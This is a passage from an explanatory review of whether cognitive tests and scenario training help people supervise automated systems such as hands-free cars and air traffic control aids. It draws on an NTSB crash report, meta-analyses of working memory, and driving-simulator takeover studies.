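# Selecting and training people to supervise automated systems: do cognitive tests and online scenario training improve outcomes?

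## What supervising automation demands, and how selection and training are judged

Many jobs, and some ordinary driving, now consist largely of supervising a machine, which means watching it work, judging it and intervening when needed. A driver sits at the wheel of a car that steers itself along the motorway, and a radiologist checks the regions that an AI tool has highlighted on a brain scan. Employers and licensing authorities who want people to supervise well have two broad options. They can use tests of mental ability to decide whom to admit, or they can train people, increasingly through online exercises that present one situation after another. Whether either option works depends on what the role requires and on what counts as doing it well.

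A crash in San Antonio, Texas, illustrates what supervising automation demands. At 9:48 p.m. on February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling along Interstate 10 at 74.7 mph while its hands-free system, BlueCruise, handled steering and speed. A Honda was stopped in the same lane. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away before the collision, and the Honda's driver died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs the last half-minute before the crash in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

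Ford had designed the cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph, because at long range the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars and cause unnecessary braking. The owner's manual did not mention the limit. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, did not activate either, so the driver was the only safeguard. The road was lit, and he had a clear line of sight for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds at his speed. But he was following directions on the centre screen to a charging station, and in the last five seconds he looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The car had alerted him that he was looking away 29 and 8 seconds before impact. Each later glance at the road reset the timer, so he got no further alert.

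The Ford's inaction counts as an automation failure even though the cruise control worked as Ford intended. The term covers any case in which an automated system acts wrongly or fails to act, with or without a warning.

### The steps of the task

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that automation leaves an operator two kinds of task, monitoring the system and taking over from it (cited in Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2017, *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*). *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes almost the same two tasks for the oversight of AI systems, and adds that people can intervene only if they understand that action is needed and have enough control to act. The two tasks divide further into five steps.

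| Step | What it asked of the San Antonio driver | Mental ability it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Keep watching | Look at the road through long stretches in which nothing happens | Sustained attention and attentional control |
| Notice the anomaly | See that the shape ahead is growing | Perception, guided by expectations |
| Judge whether the machine is wrong | Realise that the car is not slowing and will not slow | A mental model of the system, and working memory |
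| Decide | Choose between braking, changing lanes and giving the car another second | Weighing risks under time pressure |
| Act | Brake or steer without losing control | Reaction speed and practised manual skill |

Attentional control is the ability to keep attention on a goal and to move it when the situation changes. A mental model is a person's working understanding of what a system can do, when it fails and what it will do next. Working memory capacity is how much information a person can hold and use at once, and some researchers claim it predicts who copes with automation failures. The table pairs steps with abilities using only task analysis, which suggests which tests might be worth trying but doesn't show whether they predict anything.

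The steps come in order, so a lapse at the start can make the abilities needed later irrelevant. The San Antonio driver told police "I saw a black thing, and that's about all," so even excellent reflexes may not have helped him. An early lapse can also just slow the later steps. The NTSB cites a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens in which a hazard appeared just as drivers looked back at the road. Drivers who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds on average to respond and crashed more often. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds and never crashed.

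A supervisor has to judge actions they did not choose, by comparing what the machine did with what it should have done. Researchers know much less about how people do this than about how they detect their own errors, which takes little effort. Somon and colleagues describe an early experiment in which participants corrected their mistakes without any feedback. Later recordings show a distinct electrical response in the brain about 80 milliseconds after a person's own error.

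### Levels of driving automation

How much of this falls to the person depends on the system. The usual scale for cars comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023) describes it by the user's duties. Level 0 includes warnings and emergency braking. At Level 1 the car controls either its speed or its position in the lane. At Level 2 it controls both, but the driver must watch the road at all times; BlueCruise is Level 2 even in its hands-free mode. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must respond to a takeover request, which is the system's signal to resume control. Level 4 needs no driver within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and speeds it was built for. Level 5 would work almost anywhere a person could drive.

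Level 2 and Level 3 make different demands on the driver. At Level 3, the system warns the driver when it detects a problem, and the driver has to rebuild a picture of the traffic within seconds. At Level 2, the system may fail without warning. Gaube and colleagues draw a similar distinction for AI systems in general, between handover and error detection. They add a harder standard, synergy, in which the person overrides wrong outputs and accepts sound ones well enough that person and machine together outperform either alone. Evidence that someone can meet one of these demands does not necessarily show that they can meet another. For example, a driver who takes over quickly in a simulator after a loud chime might still miss a stopped car that the system did not respond to.

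### Why a reliable machine is hard to watch

Supervision gets harder in one respect as machines improve, because people are poor at finding things that almost never appear. In a laboratory experiment by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, which the NTSB also cites, participants watched brief clips of road scenes. When only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, they missed sudden and obvious hazards in 57% of trials. In an earlier experiment, half of the scenes contained a hazard, and participants reached 80% accuracy from clips of less than half a second. The participants were not driving, so these percentages will not transfer to a motorway. But rarity probably makes drivers miss more hazards too, since stopped cars in a fast lane are much rarer than one scene in a hundred.

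*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews the out-of-the-loop problem. People who have handed control to a machine lose track of what is happening, what it means and what will come next. When the machine fails, they may notice late or not at all, and they struggle to find the right response. One cause is vigilance loss, the decline over time in a person's ability to pick out rare signals. Another is mind wandering. Casner and Schooler had pilots fly landing approaches in a simulator and asked them at intervals what they were thinking about. The degree of automation is how much of the work the machine does, from highlighting information to deciding and acting. At higher degrees, pilots with no task to perform on the system thought more about unrelated matters and did not use the free time to plan ahead.

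Tired attention is only part of the explanation. In 1993 Parasuraman and colleagues gave non-pilots a flight simulation with three jobs: tracking, managing fuel and monitoring the aircraft's systems for faults. Participants who monitored by hand caught more than 70% of the faults. When automation took over the monitoring and participants kept the other two jobs, they caught substantially fewer of the faults that the automation missed. The drop disappeared when supervising the automation was their only job. So people seem to move their attention to whatever still needs them, which is sensible until the automation fails. A driver who reads navigation directions while the car steers is doing much the same.

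Misplaced trust also makes supervision harder. Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a bleed that the AI tool left unmarked. The opposite error is ignoring a machine when it is right. Trust calibration is how closely a person's reliance on a system matches the system's reliability in that situation. Simply telling people to trust the machine less can therefore make calibration worse.

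Ordinary use does not calibrate trust very well. *Trust in automated vehicles* describes an on-road study by Beggiato and colleagues, in which 15 drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control read the manual and then drove a set route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive, levelled off by the fifth and never fell much. Limitations they had read about but not met on the road dropped out of their mental models. Fifteen drivers on one route is thin evidence, but it fits the paper's argument that experience should be measured by the range of situations a person has met rather than by distance or time. If that argument is right, it is also the best theoretical case for scenario-based training, in which trainees make decisions in specific situations, presented by video, computer exercise or simulator, and receive feedback. This training can expose drivers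 to failures they might not meet in years on the road.

Selection and training may do little to help. The NTSB concludes from decades of research that humans are poorly suited to monitoring automation. Its six new recommendations cover crash data, driver monitoring, vehicle design and federal guidelines, but not testing or training drivers. If nearly everyone is equally poor at monitoring, selection will achieve little, because it depends on differences between people that a test can measure beforehand. Training can help only if people get better with practice.

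### Selection, licensing and training

Selection means choosing among applicants. For example, an air traffic agency with 1,000 applicants for 100 places can rank them and take the top 100. Licensing means barring people who fall below a minimum standard and admitting everyone else. Some authorities already have rules on who may supervise an automated system. Training, by contrast, changes what people can do. A test that works well for selection may, for statistical reasons, work badly for licensing.

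Selection and licensing rest on predictive validity, the correlation r between a test score and later performance on the job or task. To calculate r, researchers convert each person's score and performance into standard deviations above or below the average, multiply the two, and average the products across people. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the score and performance have no linear relationship. The square of r is the share of the variance in performance that the test score explains. A test with r = 0.3 explains 9%, and the other 91% comes from everything else about the person and the situation.

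A test that explains nine percent of the variation in performance is useful to an employer with many applicants. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, hiring the top tenth of scorers raises average performance by about half a standard deviation over hiring at random. The same test is a weak guide to how any one person will perform. Someone who scores in the top half has about a 60% chance of performing in the top half, compared with 50% if the test predicted nothing. An employer can accept many individual errors as long as average performance rises, but a licensing authority that refuses a licence has to defend its decision about that individual.

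The size of r also depends on how performance is measured. Suppose that one driver in 100 crashes, and that the lowest-scoring 1% on some test are exactly the drivers who crash. The test would identify every driver who crashes, yet r would be only about 0.27, because crashes are rare and scores still vary widely among the other 99% of drivers. A low correlation with accidents is therefore weak grounds for rejecting a test. A test that correlates highly with simulator scores may still not predict accidents.

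Training needs a different measure, usually the four-level scheme of the American researcher Donald Kirkpatrick (unrelated to the levels of driving automation). Reaction is what trainees think of the course. Learning is what they know or can do at the end. Behaviour is what they then do on the job, and results are the outcomes that justified the training, such as fewer crashes. For learning to change behaviour, trainees must carry what they learned over to the real task, which is called transfer.

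Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. The NTSB found evidence that the San Antonio driver understood what BlueCruise could and could not do. He may not have known about the 65 mph limit, which the manual left out, but he would probably have passed a quiz on his duty to watch the road. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes that the benefits of measures such as training overseers appear inconsistent. Some of that inconsistency could arise because studies measured different levels.

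### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Even at the level of behaviour, the obvious measure can mislead. A person who overrides the machine every time will catch every failure. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, therefore treat the detection of wrong outputs as a signal detection problem, which separates how well people tell faulty cases from sound ones (sensitivity) from how ready they are to call a case faulty (response bias). A hit is a failure that the person catches. A false alarm is a sound case that the person wrongly overrides. The standard measure of sensitivity is

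d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle: z(50%) is 0 and z(80%) is about 0.84. A d' of 0 means that the person cannot tell faulty from sound at all.

Take 100 cases, of which 10 are failures, and one person before and after a course.

| | Failures caught (of 10) | Sound cases overridden (of 90) | z(hit rate) | z(false alarm rate) | d' |
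|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5 | 5 | 0 | −1.59 | about 1.6 |
| After training | 8 | 30 | 0.84 | −0.43 | about 1.3 |

The trained person catches more failures but is worse at telling failures from correct operation. The course has mostly made them more suspicious. If they had kept their original ability to tell the two apart and only become more willing to override, they would have caught nearly 9 of the 10 failures with 30 false alarms, so telling them to be more suspicious might have worked better than the course.

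A lower d' does not settle whether the course was worthwhile, because some errors do more harm than others. The course led to 3 more catches and 25 more needless overrides, which is a net benefit if a missed failure does more than about eight times as much harm as a needless override. That may well be true on a motorway, although Ford's engineers faced the same kind of trade-off and decided that, above 65 mph, braking for phantom obstacles was the greater worry. But the extra catches came from making people more suspicious, which does not require a training course.

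Ten failures are also too few to estimate d' reliably. If the trained person had caught 9 instead of 8, d' would have been about 1.7, and the course would have seemed to improve discrimination. The easy way to get enough failures per person in an afternoon's experiment is to make them common, but real supervision is hard because failures are rare.

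## Laboratory studies of mental ability and automation failures

In a laboratory, researchers can control when automation fails and give every participant the same failure. In these studies, people who score well on tests of working memory or spatial ability tend to do better on tasks they share with automation. It is much less clear whether they are also better at catching the automation's failures, because few experiments measure this separately and those few have conflicting results.

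### The Air Force meta-analysis

The US Air Force wanted to know whether highly automated jobs require aptitudes that its entry tests don't measure. *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction* (Brady, Shermadou and colleagues, 2020) pooled the results of earlier studies to find out. It included studies that measured at least one of the personal characteristics and one of the outcomes it examined. For the results on performance with automation, participants also had to work with automation during the task, which excluded experiments in which people steered a drone by remote control with no automated help. When a paper didn't report the correlations, the team calculated them from other statistics or got them from the researchers.

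They then averaged the correlations, giving larger studies more weight:

average r = Σ(n × r) / Σn

where n is the number of people in each study. For example, if a study of 20 people found r = 0.6 and a study of 80 found r = 0.3, the weighted average is 0.36.

Spatial ability, the skill of turning and rearranging shapes in the mind, correlated most strongly with people's performance when working with automation, at 0.52. The team also looked at multitasking and at monitoring tasks such as vigilance tests. In the table below, fluid intelligence means the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems.

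| | Performance with automation | Monitoring | Multitasking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Attentional control (self-reported) | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Fluid intelligence | no studies found | 0.40 | 0.42 |

(The text on monitoring calls its outcome "multitasking" in places. This looks like a slip, because a separate passage gives the multitasking results.)

These are large correlations for personnel testing. Spatial ability would explain 27% of the variance in performance with automation, and working memory 18%. Brady and colleagues suggest that working memory might be especially useful for selection, and that the US military's existing test batteries probably already measure it.

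The evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. Most of it comes from small human factors experiments whose results varied from study to study. The personality results are especially uncertain because they rest on only a handful of studies. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation between extraversion and performance with automation ran from −0.44 to 0.36, so extraversion could be a serious handicap, a real advantage or irrelevant. There were also too few studies to test whether the correlations depend on the type of task or on how reliable the automation is. The figures for attentional control come from questionnaires that ask people how well they focus and shift their attention, rather than from observing how well they do it.

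Monitoring tasks don't always involve automation. Someone who watches a screen for a rare signal has to stay alert, but doesn't have to judge whether a machine has made a mistake. So the correlation of 0.40 for fluid intelligence is at best indirect evidence about supervising automation.

Brady and colleagues found no studies that related general mental ability to performance with automation. This gap matters because general mental ability predicts performance in most jobs, with statistically corrected correlations of 0.40 or more in the meta-analyses they cite, and is closely related to working memory. An employer who already tests general ability might therefore learn very little from adding a working memory test. To find out, researchers would have to give both tests to the same people and check whether the working memory test improves the prediction.

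Conscientious people did somewhat better at monitoring (r = 0.19) but very slightly worse at multitasking (r = −0.07), and every multitasking study in the analysis found a negative correlation. One possible reason is that they prefer to do things themselves. Brady and colleagues cite an experiment by Lin in which conscientious people relied less on automation when the workload was high, and performed worse. Many supervisory roles involve both tasks, so hiring for conscientiousness could improve monitoring but worsen multitasking.

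### Good overall performance can hide missed failures

The biggest problem with applying the meta-analysis to supervision is that each experimenter chose what to score as "performance with automation". Wright, Chen and Barnes, for example, had participants supervise a convoy of crewed and uncrewed vehicles with three levels of automated assistance. Participants also had to identify targets and maintain situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening around them and what is likely to happen next. More assistance generally improved performance and reduced workload, and the effects differed with spatial ability and self-reported attentional control. These results are useful for deciding how much assistance to give an operator, but they provide little evidence about who would notice that the assistance was wrong.

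A person's overall score can hide how well they catch automation failures. Suppose an automated aid is right in 80 cases out of 100. Anna gets the right answer in 72 of those 80 cases, but in only 4 of the 20 where the aid is wrong. Ben gets 64 of the 80 and 10 of the 20. Anna ranks higher overall, with 76 to Ben's 74, even though Ben caught more than twice as many failures. If the aid were wrong only once in 100 cases, catching that failure would add just one point to the score.

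A test could therefore correlate at 0.43 with overall performance and have no correlation at all with catching failures.

### Working memory when the automation is wrong

Rovira, Pak and McLaughlin (*Effects of individual differences in working memory on performance and trust*) compared correct with incorrect automation and varied the degree of automation. When the automation was correct, a higher degree helped people. When it was wrong, a higher degree made their performance worse, especially if they had lower working memory. People with lower working memory also trusted the automation more.

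This is the best laboratory support for using working memory to select supervisors. People with limited working memory may prefer to trust a machine because they find it hard to hold its recommendation in mind while working out an alternative to check it against. But the link between working memory and trust is a correlation, so it can't show that limited working memory causes the trust.

The participants were young adults, and a similar experiment with older adults had quite different results. Higher working memory helped the older adults when the automation was right, but they all performed poorly when it was wrong, whatever their working memory. This could be a floor effect, in which a task is so hard that nearly everyone fails it and there is little variation left for a test to predict. Even so, the result weakens the case for using working memory tests to find people who will cope with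 failures.

Leidheiser (2016), in *The Effects of Age and Working Memory Demands on Automation-Induced Complacency*, a master's thesis at Clemson University, tested the idea more directly. He analysed data from 40 students and 42 adults aged 65 to 75. Participants had to pick the friendly unit and the enemy unit that were closest together on a grid, while also watching a panel for a radio call sign. An automated table of distances helped them. In half of the trials it listed all nine possible pairs (the lower degree of automation), and in the other half it listed only the three best pairs, with the shortest distance at the top (the higher degree). The distances in the table were wrong in 32 of each participant's 160 trials, and participants had been warned in the instructions that the aid was not perfect.

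Participants picked the right pair 69% of the time when the table was right and 42% when it was wrong. Leidheiser measured working memory by having them solve simple maths problems while remembering a series of letters. Among the older adults, working memory correlated with accuracy across all trials at about 0.43 for the lower degree of automation and 0.34 for the higher. Leidheiser takes this difference to confirm that the fuller table demanded more working memory, but with 42 people a gap that small could easily be due to chance. Among the students, working memory did not significantly predict accuracy.

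He then tested whether working memory predicts complacency, meaning reliance on automation without enough checking. He scored complacency by comparing each person's accuracy and speed when the automation was correct with their accuracy and speed when it failed. After controlling for age, working memory explained only a further 1.3% of the variance with the higher degree of automation, which was not statistically significant. People with higher working memory were very slightly more complacent, the opposite of what was expected.

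With a sample of 82 people, this null result is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.3, where a negative number would mean that working memory protects against complacency. A strong protective effect on this measure is therefore unlikely. However, the measure gives a higher complacency score to a person who does very well when the aid is right and moderately well when it is wrong than to someone who is mediocre throughout. Older adults with better working memory were more accurate overall, so this scoring could have hidden a real advantage. Leidheiser says that the findings do not disprove a role for working memory.

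The comparison between the age groups avoids this scoring problem. The older adults' working memory scores were about one standard deviation lower than the students', a large gap. Yet the two groups did about equally well when the automation failed, with 39% and 40% correct under the lower degree of automation and 44% each under the higher. However, the older adults had 20 seconds for each trial while the students had 10, and the older adults took almost twice as long on average. Perhaps extra time can make up for lower working memory, which would help a radiologist who can take another look at a scan much more than a driver approaching a stopped car.

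In Leidheiser's study, automation failures also did no more damage at the higher degree of automation, whereas Rovira, Pak and McLaughlin found that failures did more damage at a higher degree. Leidheiser's task therefore did not really create the condition in which Rovira and colleagues found that working memory mattered most.

### One failure after another

Real emergencies often involve more than one failure, and people who are busy with the first can be slow to react to the second. Researchers call this cognitive lock-up. Meike Jipp of the German Aerospace Center tested who is most prone to it. According to EHS Today, a workplace safety trade magazine, she had 85 students aged 18 to 39 monitor displays similar to those in an Airbus A320. The autopilot failed first, and in some cases another failure followed.

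In *Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures*, Jipp reports that participants reacted more slowly to the second failure than to the first. Those with better working memory and sustained attention reacted faster to both, with a small advantage at the first failure and a larger one at the second. She argues that employers should consider selecting operators for these abilities, and that training could help people who score low on them.

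The case for selection therefore depends on the kind of failure. In a control room or a cockpit, where one fault can set off several others, the ability to break off from a first problem could be worth testing for. Jipp's results suggest that high scorers would have only a small advantage in the San Antonio crash, where there was one failure before the impact.

Her participants also monitored displays that included engine warnings, so the results may not apply to the silent failures of a Level 2 car.

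### Skill at the underlying task

An alternative to testing general abilities, such as working memory and sustained attention, is to test people on the task that the machine has taken over. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024), in *Operator selection for human-automation teaming*, did this for air traffic control. Participants first judged whether pairs of aircraft were in conflict, by comparing when each would reach the point where their paths crossed. They then supervised automation that partly or fully detected and resolved such conflicts. When the automation failed, participants who had done better on the first task intervened faster and more accurately.

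This makes sense because a person who can't tell whether two aircraft are on course to pass too close together can't tell that the automation has missed a conflict, however attentively they watch. But manual skill left much of the variance in intervention unexplained. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that future research should look at other cognitive skills. Some of the unexplained variance may also be measurement noise.

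The finding is appealing in practice because a test of the underlying task resembles the job, which makes it easy to design and to defend to applicants. The finding also supports training at least as much as selection, since people can practise spotting conflicts and a course might close a skill gap between two applicants.

Manual skill will probably predict less in ordinary driving than in air traffic control. Deciding whether two aircraft will conflict is hard, so people differ in how well they do it, but almost any licensed driver who sees a stopped car ahead knows that it is dangerous. The hard part for the driver is looking at the road and realising in time that the automated car will not brake, and a test of manual driving skill might not measure either.

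Multitasking ability lies between a general ability and a job skill. *One size fits one* (Greenwell-Barnden, Bender and colleagues, 2019), a project for the Australian army, measured it with a set of cognitive tasks. Participants then worked in simulated air traffic control, with or without automation. They accepted aircraft entering their sector, handed off those leaving it, and watched for conflicts. They also answered questions about the traffic, such as which aircraft was at the same altitude as another.

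People with better multitasking ability were better at detecting conflicts and keeping track of the traffic. Automation improved neither, and the link with ability was similar with or without it. But the effect of automation on accepting and handing off aircraft did depend on multitasking ability. The researchers conclude that the army should match people to roles and tailor automation to the person. *How Multi-Tasking Ability Impacts Performance, Workload, Situation Awareness, Stress and Trust* (2026) examines whether multitasking ability changes both the benefits and drawbacks of supervising automation that makes mistakes.

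### Do able people watch better, or just do the task better?

Two explanations could account for the link between ability and better performance when automation fails. Able people may be better at monitoring the machine, perhaps because they keep their attention on it for longer, remember what it has done and suspect a problem sooner. Or they may be better at the task itself, and no better at supervising than you would expect from their skill at the task.

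These explanations are hard to separate because a failure trial is partly a test of manual performance. When an automated aid gives the wrong answer, the participant has to work out the right one without help. If people with high working memory are better at the manual task, they will do better when the automation is wrong, even if they check it no more often than anyone else. When the automation is right, it supplies the answer, so the difference in skill doesn't show. Either explanation would therefore predict what Rovira, Pak and McLaughlin found, that working memory matters most when highly automated systems fail.

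A better test is to measure manual skill as well, and to see whether ability still predicts failure catching among people who are equally skilled. The usual statistic is the partial correlation:

r(A,C given M) = [r(A,C) − r(A,M) × r(M,C)] / √[(1 − r(A,M)²) × (1 − r(M,C)²)]

where A is ability, C is catching failures and M is manual skill. Suppose ability correlates at 0.3 with catching failures, and manual skill correlates at 0.5 with each of them. The partial correlation is then (0.3 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.07. In this made-up example, nearly all of the apparent benefit of ability comes from manual skill, and an employer would do better to test the skill directly.

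There is some evidence that working memory helps with monitoring. Brady and colleagues cite work by Unsworth and others in which people with higher working memory stayed alert better through long periods when nothing happened. This may be partly because working memory tests also measure control of attention. In *Working Memory Capacity Depends on Attention Control, but Not Selective Attention*, attention control explained differences in people's working memory capacity, but the ability to filter out irrelevant information did not. Attention control may also explain some differences, beyond those explained by working memory, in how well people make decisions with an automated aid. That would fit the idea that keeping attention on the goal helps people do this work.

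Other results fit the idea that able people simply do the task better. Griffiths and colleagues found that manual skill predicts interventions. Greenwell-Barnden and colleagues found that multitasking ability predicts conflict detection about equally with and without automation, which is hard to explain if multitasking ability mainly helps people monitor the automation. Leidheiser found that older adults with better working memory were more accurate but not less complacent. These results aren't decisive, but task skill looks like the better-supported explanation, at least for experiments in which failures are fairly common and participants know to expect them.

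Jipp's results don't fully fit either account. The advantage of high scorers grew at the second failure, when they already knew that something was wrong. The ability to stop working on one problem and turn to another may have helped them.

How well someone monitors automation also varies over time. In *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024) studied whether operators' workload, fatigue and trust predict how well they perform after the automation fails. To the extent that such states matter, a test taken at hiring will not measure them on the job, since even an operator with excellent working memory can be tired on a night shift.

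### Unexpected objects

Both explanations assume that the supervisor notices something. People can fail to see an object in plain view when their attention is on something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, people counting basketball passes in a film can miss a person in a gorilla suit who walks among the players. High working memory does not reliably predict who sees the gorilla, which suggests that it does not make people more alert to unexpected things in general.

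This is a serious problem for the claim that able people are better at monitoring. It doesn't directly contradict the automation experiments, because participants in those usually have some reason to expect a failure. Leidheiser told his participants that the aid was imperfect, and it then gave wrong distances in a fifth of the trials. People who have been warned can decide to check the table, and working memory may help them do so. A driver whose car has handled every previous journey has much less reason to check. Ability may well help people catch errors mainly when they already suspect one.

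The same problem limits the case for manual skill. An expert at judging conflicts between aircraft still has to notice the right pair, and a laboratory test that presents one pair at a time does not measure whether they would notice it.

### What one or two failures can measure

The obvious way to study unexpected failures is to give each participant only one. This works well for comparing groups. If 60 of 100 people catch the failure with one display and 40 of 100 catch it with another, the first display probably makes the failure easier to catch. But the design is poorly suited to comparing individuals, because researchers can learn very little about a person from a single catch or miss.

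To see how badly, suppose that people's true chances of catching a failure average 50%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The best supervisors would then catch around 80% of failures and the worst around 20%, so the differences between people are large. With k failures each, a person's score is the share they caught. The correlation between that score and any ability test shrinks by a factor of

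√[0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.2275/k)]

Here 0.0225 is the variance in true ability (0.15 squared) and 0.2275/k is the variance from luck. The table shows the expected results for a test whose true correlation with catching failures is 0.4. The last column gives the number of participants a study would need for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

| Failures per person | Correlation the study would find, on average | Participants needed |
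|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | about 540 |
| 2 | 0.16 | about 295 |
| 10 | 0.28 | about 95 |
| 32 | 0.35 | about 60 |

With one failure per person, even a perfect test of the ability to catch failures would correlate at only 0.30 with whether the person caught it. A small experiment that finds no link between ability and catching the failure is therefore very weak evidence that there is none. A driving simulator study with one takeover per driver would have the same problem. Reaction times help somewhat because they distinguish quick responses from slow ones, but a single reaction time still depends a lot on where the person happened to be looking. But if researchers mostly publish significant results, published correlations from small studies will tend to be too high, because only chance overestimates would have reached significance.

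Including more failures in a study makes the measurement more precise, but it also changes the task, because after the first failure people know that the machine can fail. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, gave participants tasks in which the agent's work contained a silent defect, meaning one that showed no visible sign. Participants resolved 12 of 24 defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive. If it holds up, whether a person catches a failure depends heavily on what happened just before, and in a study with one or two failures this could easily look like a difference between people.

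Participants often expressed high confidence after missing a defect, and seeing their results from the previous round did not correct this overconfidence. Those who found defects tended to spend longer on the task and to pause more without typing. Researchers might learn more about people by measuring how they check a machine's work over many ordinary cases than by observing one or two failures, but they would still have to show that this measure predicts who catches the failures.

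An experiment with many failures is useful for selection only if the people who catch the twentieth failure would also catch the first. Jipp's study gives some reason to doubt this, because ability mattered more at the second failure than at the first. Her second failure came very soon after the first, so the result might not hold for later failures that occur one at a time. But if ability generally matters more once people know that something can go wrong, experiments with frequent failures will overstate how much a high score helps when a previously reliable machine first fails.

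## Simulator studies of which drivers take over safely

Driving simulators come closer to real supervision than most laboratory tasks, and they let researchers stage a crash without hurting anyone. Most takeover experiments vary the situation, such as the warning sound or traffic density. Only a few measure drivers' abilities beforehand and check who takes over safely. Their results offer some support for the idea that working memory helps, but not enough to justify testing drivers. In most of these few studies, an alarm also signaled when to take over.

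### One emergency, 113 drivers

The largest of these experiments, *Highly automated driving* (2025), comes from Université Gustave Eiffel near Paris and three other French institutions. The researchers recruited 118 drivers aged 20 to 60 but excluded five from the analysis because of technical problems or because the driver took over improperly, for instance by losing control of the car or never responding to the takeover request. A selection test most needs to identify drivers who take over improperly, so excluding even a few of them makes the results less useful for selecting drivers.

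Each driver spent about an hour and a half on tests. In the three visual tests, drivers kept a mouse cursor on a moving ball, steered one ball clear of several others, and tracked four of eight moving balls. The six cognitive tests covered working memory, planning, switching between tasks, and inhibitory control (the ability to ignore distractions and stop an action already under way). The tests, together with age, annual mileage and years since getting a licence, gave 15 measures per driver.

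In the simulator, drivers first practised switching the automation on and off. They then read scrolling text on a side screen while their Level 3 car followed another vehicle at 110 km/h. After about six minutes the text stopped. Two seconds later, the vehicle in front moved left and revealed a stationary car, and the system issued a takeover request eight seconds before the drivers' car would have hit it. Two faster cars were approaching from behind in the left lane. The first entered the blind spot three seconds after the request, so drivers had five seconds after the text stopped to spot it in the mirror.

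Sixty-three drivers avoided every other vehicle and 50 collided, mostly with the first of the fast cars. Braking would have been enough to avoid a crash. The obstacle was about 245 metres away when the takeover request came, and a car braking hard from 110 km/h on a dry road stops in roughly 60 to 80 metres. A driver could have looked around for five seconds and still stopped in time. Of the 63 who avoided a collision, 41 stopped or slowed down a great deal before changing lanes. So the experiment mainly tested whether people under pressure would swerve into a lane they hadn't checked.

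### How good is 71% accuracy?

Individually, the tests predicted very little. Only two of the 15 measures differed significantly between drivers who collided and drivers who didn't. Drivers who avoided a collision did better on the Corsi test, in which people reproduce the order in which squares light up on a grid, and were slower to cancel an action in a test of inhibitory control. Neither difference would remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. If all 15 measures were independent and unrelated to crashing, about one study in six would find two or more significant differences. The Corsi result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.21, which explains 4% of the variance.

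The researchers then built a statistical model from each possible subset of the 15 measures, 32,767 in all, and kept the one that predicted best. It used five measures and correctly predicted the outcome for 80 of the 113 drivers (70.79%). The researchers describe this as about 20% above chance, which compares the model with a coin toss. But most drivers in the sample avoided a collision, so guessing "no collision" for every driver would also have been right more than half the time.

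| Way of predicting | Drivers predicted correctly (of 113) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess "no collision" | 63 | 55.8% |
| Model with all 15 measures | 68 | 60.2% |
| Model with the five measures, scores shuffled at random | typically about 70 | about 62% |
| Model with the best five measures | 80 | 70.8% |

The researchers didn't test the final model on a separate group of drivers. They did use leave-one-out, which fits a model to 112 drivers, predicts the remaining one, and repeats this for every driver. That is a fair test of a model chosen in advance, but they used the same predictions to choose the final model from 32,767 candidates, and with so many candidates some will do well by luck.

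They also shuffled the scores on the five selected measures among the drivers 10,000 times, and no shuffled version predicted as well as the original. This is somewhat reassuring, but they shuffled the scores only after the search had selected the measures, and a stricter test would have repeated the whole search for every shuffle. The shuffled scores also contained no information about who would crash, yet models using them typically classified about seven more drivers correctly than guessing the same outcome for everyone would have. This suggests that the procedure overstates the accuracy of any model. Accuracy for new drivers may well be nearer 60% than 71%.

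Even at face value, the model missed 20 of the 50 drivers who collided and wrongly flagged 13 of the 63 who didn't, a d' of about 1.1.

### Which abilities went with avoiding a crash

The table shows how the five measures relate to success in the final model. The paper describes its figures as changes in the probability of success, but this kind of model gives changes in the odds. The last column converts them to changes in probability for a driver with the sample's average 56% chance of avoiding a collision, when one measure rises by one standard deviation.

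| Measure | One standard deviation | Change in the odds of success | New chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial working memory (Corsi test) | 2 levels | +56% | 66% |
| Hand-eye coordination (following a ball with the mouse) | 8.9 percentage points | +42% | 64% |
| Annual mileage | about 17,600 km | +24% | 61% |
| Ignoring distracting arrows | 2.8 percentage points | −30% | 47% |
| Cancelling an action | 39 milliseconds faster | −34% | 45% |

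The working memory result fits the laboratory correlations and has a plausible mechanism, since drivers had five seconds to work out where three other vehicles were and how fast they were going. After the drive, they marked on a diagram where they had seen the vehicles, and those who had avoided a collision were somewhat more accurate.

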